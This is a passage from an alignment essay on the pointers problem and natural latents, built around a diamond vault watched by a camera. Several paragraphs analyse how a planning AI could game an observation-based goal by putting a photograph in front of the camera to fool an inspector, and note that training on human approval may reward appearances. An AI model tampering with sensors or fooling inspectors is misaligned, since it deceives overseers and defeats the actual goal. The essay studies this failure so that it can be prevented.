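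Suppose a diamond goes into the box in half of all clips, and the clips are otherwise alike. The diamond is still there at the end with probability 0.95, and then the box opens. Let $\Lambda$ be whether the box holds a diamond when it opens. The later frames show this directly, so $H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$. The earlier frames leave some doubt only when a diamond went in:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(-0.95\log_2 0.95 - 0.05\log_2 0.05\right) \approx 0.14 \text{ bits}$$

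Mediation holds exactly, because the later frames depend only on whether the diamond is there. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem then guarantees that any other exact mediator between the two sets of frames leaves at most $2\epsilon$ of uncertainty about $\Lambda$, or about 0.29 bits, compared with about 1 bit without any information. So if two models make the same predictions and each has a variable that explains how the earlier frames relate to the later ones, both variables contain most of the information about the diamond.

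They also prove the converse. Another model could use either the earlier frames or the later frames as its latent variable, since each set counts as a mediator. A variable that is guaranteed to translate must therefore be recoverable from each set alone. In real footage, the wall's colour and the lighting also link the earlier frames to the later ones, so the natural latent, if there is one, would describe everything that stays the same, and the diamond would be only part of it.

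The theory can pick out the wrong thing in the photograph case. Suppose the vault holds either a diamond or a ruby, and a thief always puts up a photograph of whichever it was. The earlier and later frames both reveal which gem the picture shows, and nothing else connects them. The picture's content is therefore a natural latent, while the gem's continued presence isn't, because no frame reveals it. To make the gem's presence a natural latent, the designers would need other observations that each show whether the gem is there, such as those from a scale under the pedestal and a second camera behind the photograph.

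### What the theorem leaves open about trained networks

The theorem applies to models that make the same predictions. The released V-JEPA 2 doesn't meet that condition, because it predicts an empty box where a person expects a ball. A trained network also doesn't have to contain a single variable that mediates between past and future frames. A generator that stores all its past frames does have a mediator, but only because the stored frames themselves count as one.

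In that example, the diamond's presence may be a function of the stored frames even though the network never computes it. A goal needs a variable that designers can find and that the model uses, and the theorem doesn't guarantee either property.

Wentworth and Lorell expect, but do not present as a theorem, that trained systems will often come to use natural latents when they exist. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between two sets of observations, so using it should help a system with limited capacity. The belief-probe results are a counterexample to any strong version of this claim, because whether a ball is in a rigid box is a very stable fact, and the released predictor mostly failed to use it.

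### Does a goal need a pointer at all?

All of this assumes that designers must find the diamond inside the model and attach a goal to it. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) notes that this framing assumes a system learns values or designers load them into it, and that some approaches do neither. Wentworth makes an exception for AI that purely imitates people. A robot trained to copy a careful guard would close the box and stay beside it, without comparing predicted worlds. He sees a drawback in that such a system inherits people's shortcomings.

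Designers could also keep a goal about observations but choose better observations. Suppose an inspector will later take down anything in front of the camera and open the box, and the goal is for the camera to show the diamond afterward. If the inspector always notices a photograph, the box scores 0.95 and the photograph 0.10, the same as under the goal about the diamond itself. If the inspector is imperfect, and the photograph fools them with probability $f$ when the diamond is gone, the photograph scores $0.10 + 0.90f$, which beats the box only when $f$ is above about 0.94.

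This works well when the planner has few options. But a planner that searches through very many plans may find one with a high $f$, so the inspector's average success against ordinary thieves is little evidence of how it would do against that plan. Christiano and colleagues similarly object that adding more sensors may fail against complicated enough plans, and they would rather not depend on sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it. The approach also requires an inspection to take place. In Wentworth's example, someone hopes that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily, but may never find out.

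The designers might instead tell the system in plain words to keep the diamond in the vault. A system that is good at language could understand exactly what they mean. But understanding the instruction doesn't make it the system's goal if training rewards the system whenever a person watching the camera approves.

A system that plans needs object permanence even if its goal refers only to what the camera will show, not to the object itself. To score the inspection correctly, the planner has to predict what the inspector will find, and a model that loses hidden objects will predict an empty box. The planner would then rate guarding the box as a failure.

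The opposing view is strongest for systems that don't plan. An ordinary safe protects a diamond without representing it, because its builders anticipated how thieves might try to open it. A robot with a fixed routine can also protect the diamond without representing it if its designers foresaw the situations it will meet. But the robot needs to track the diamond when the right action depends on where the diamond has gone.
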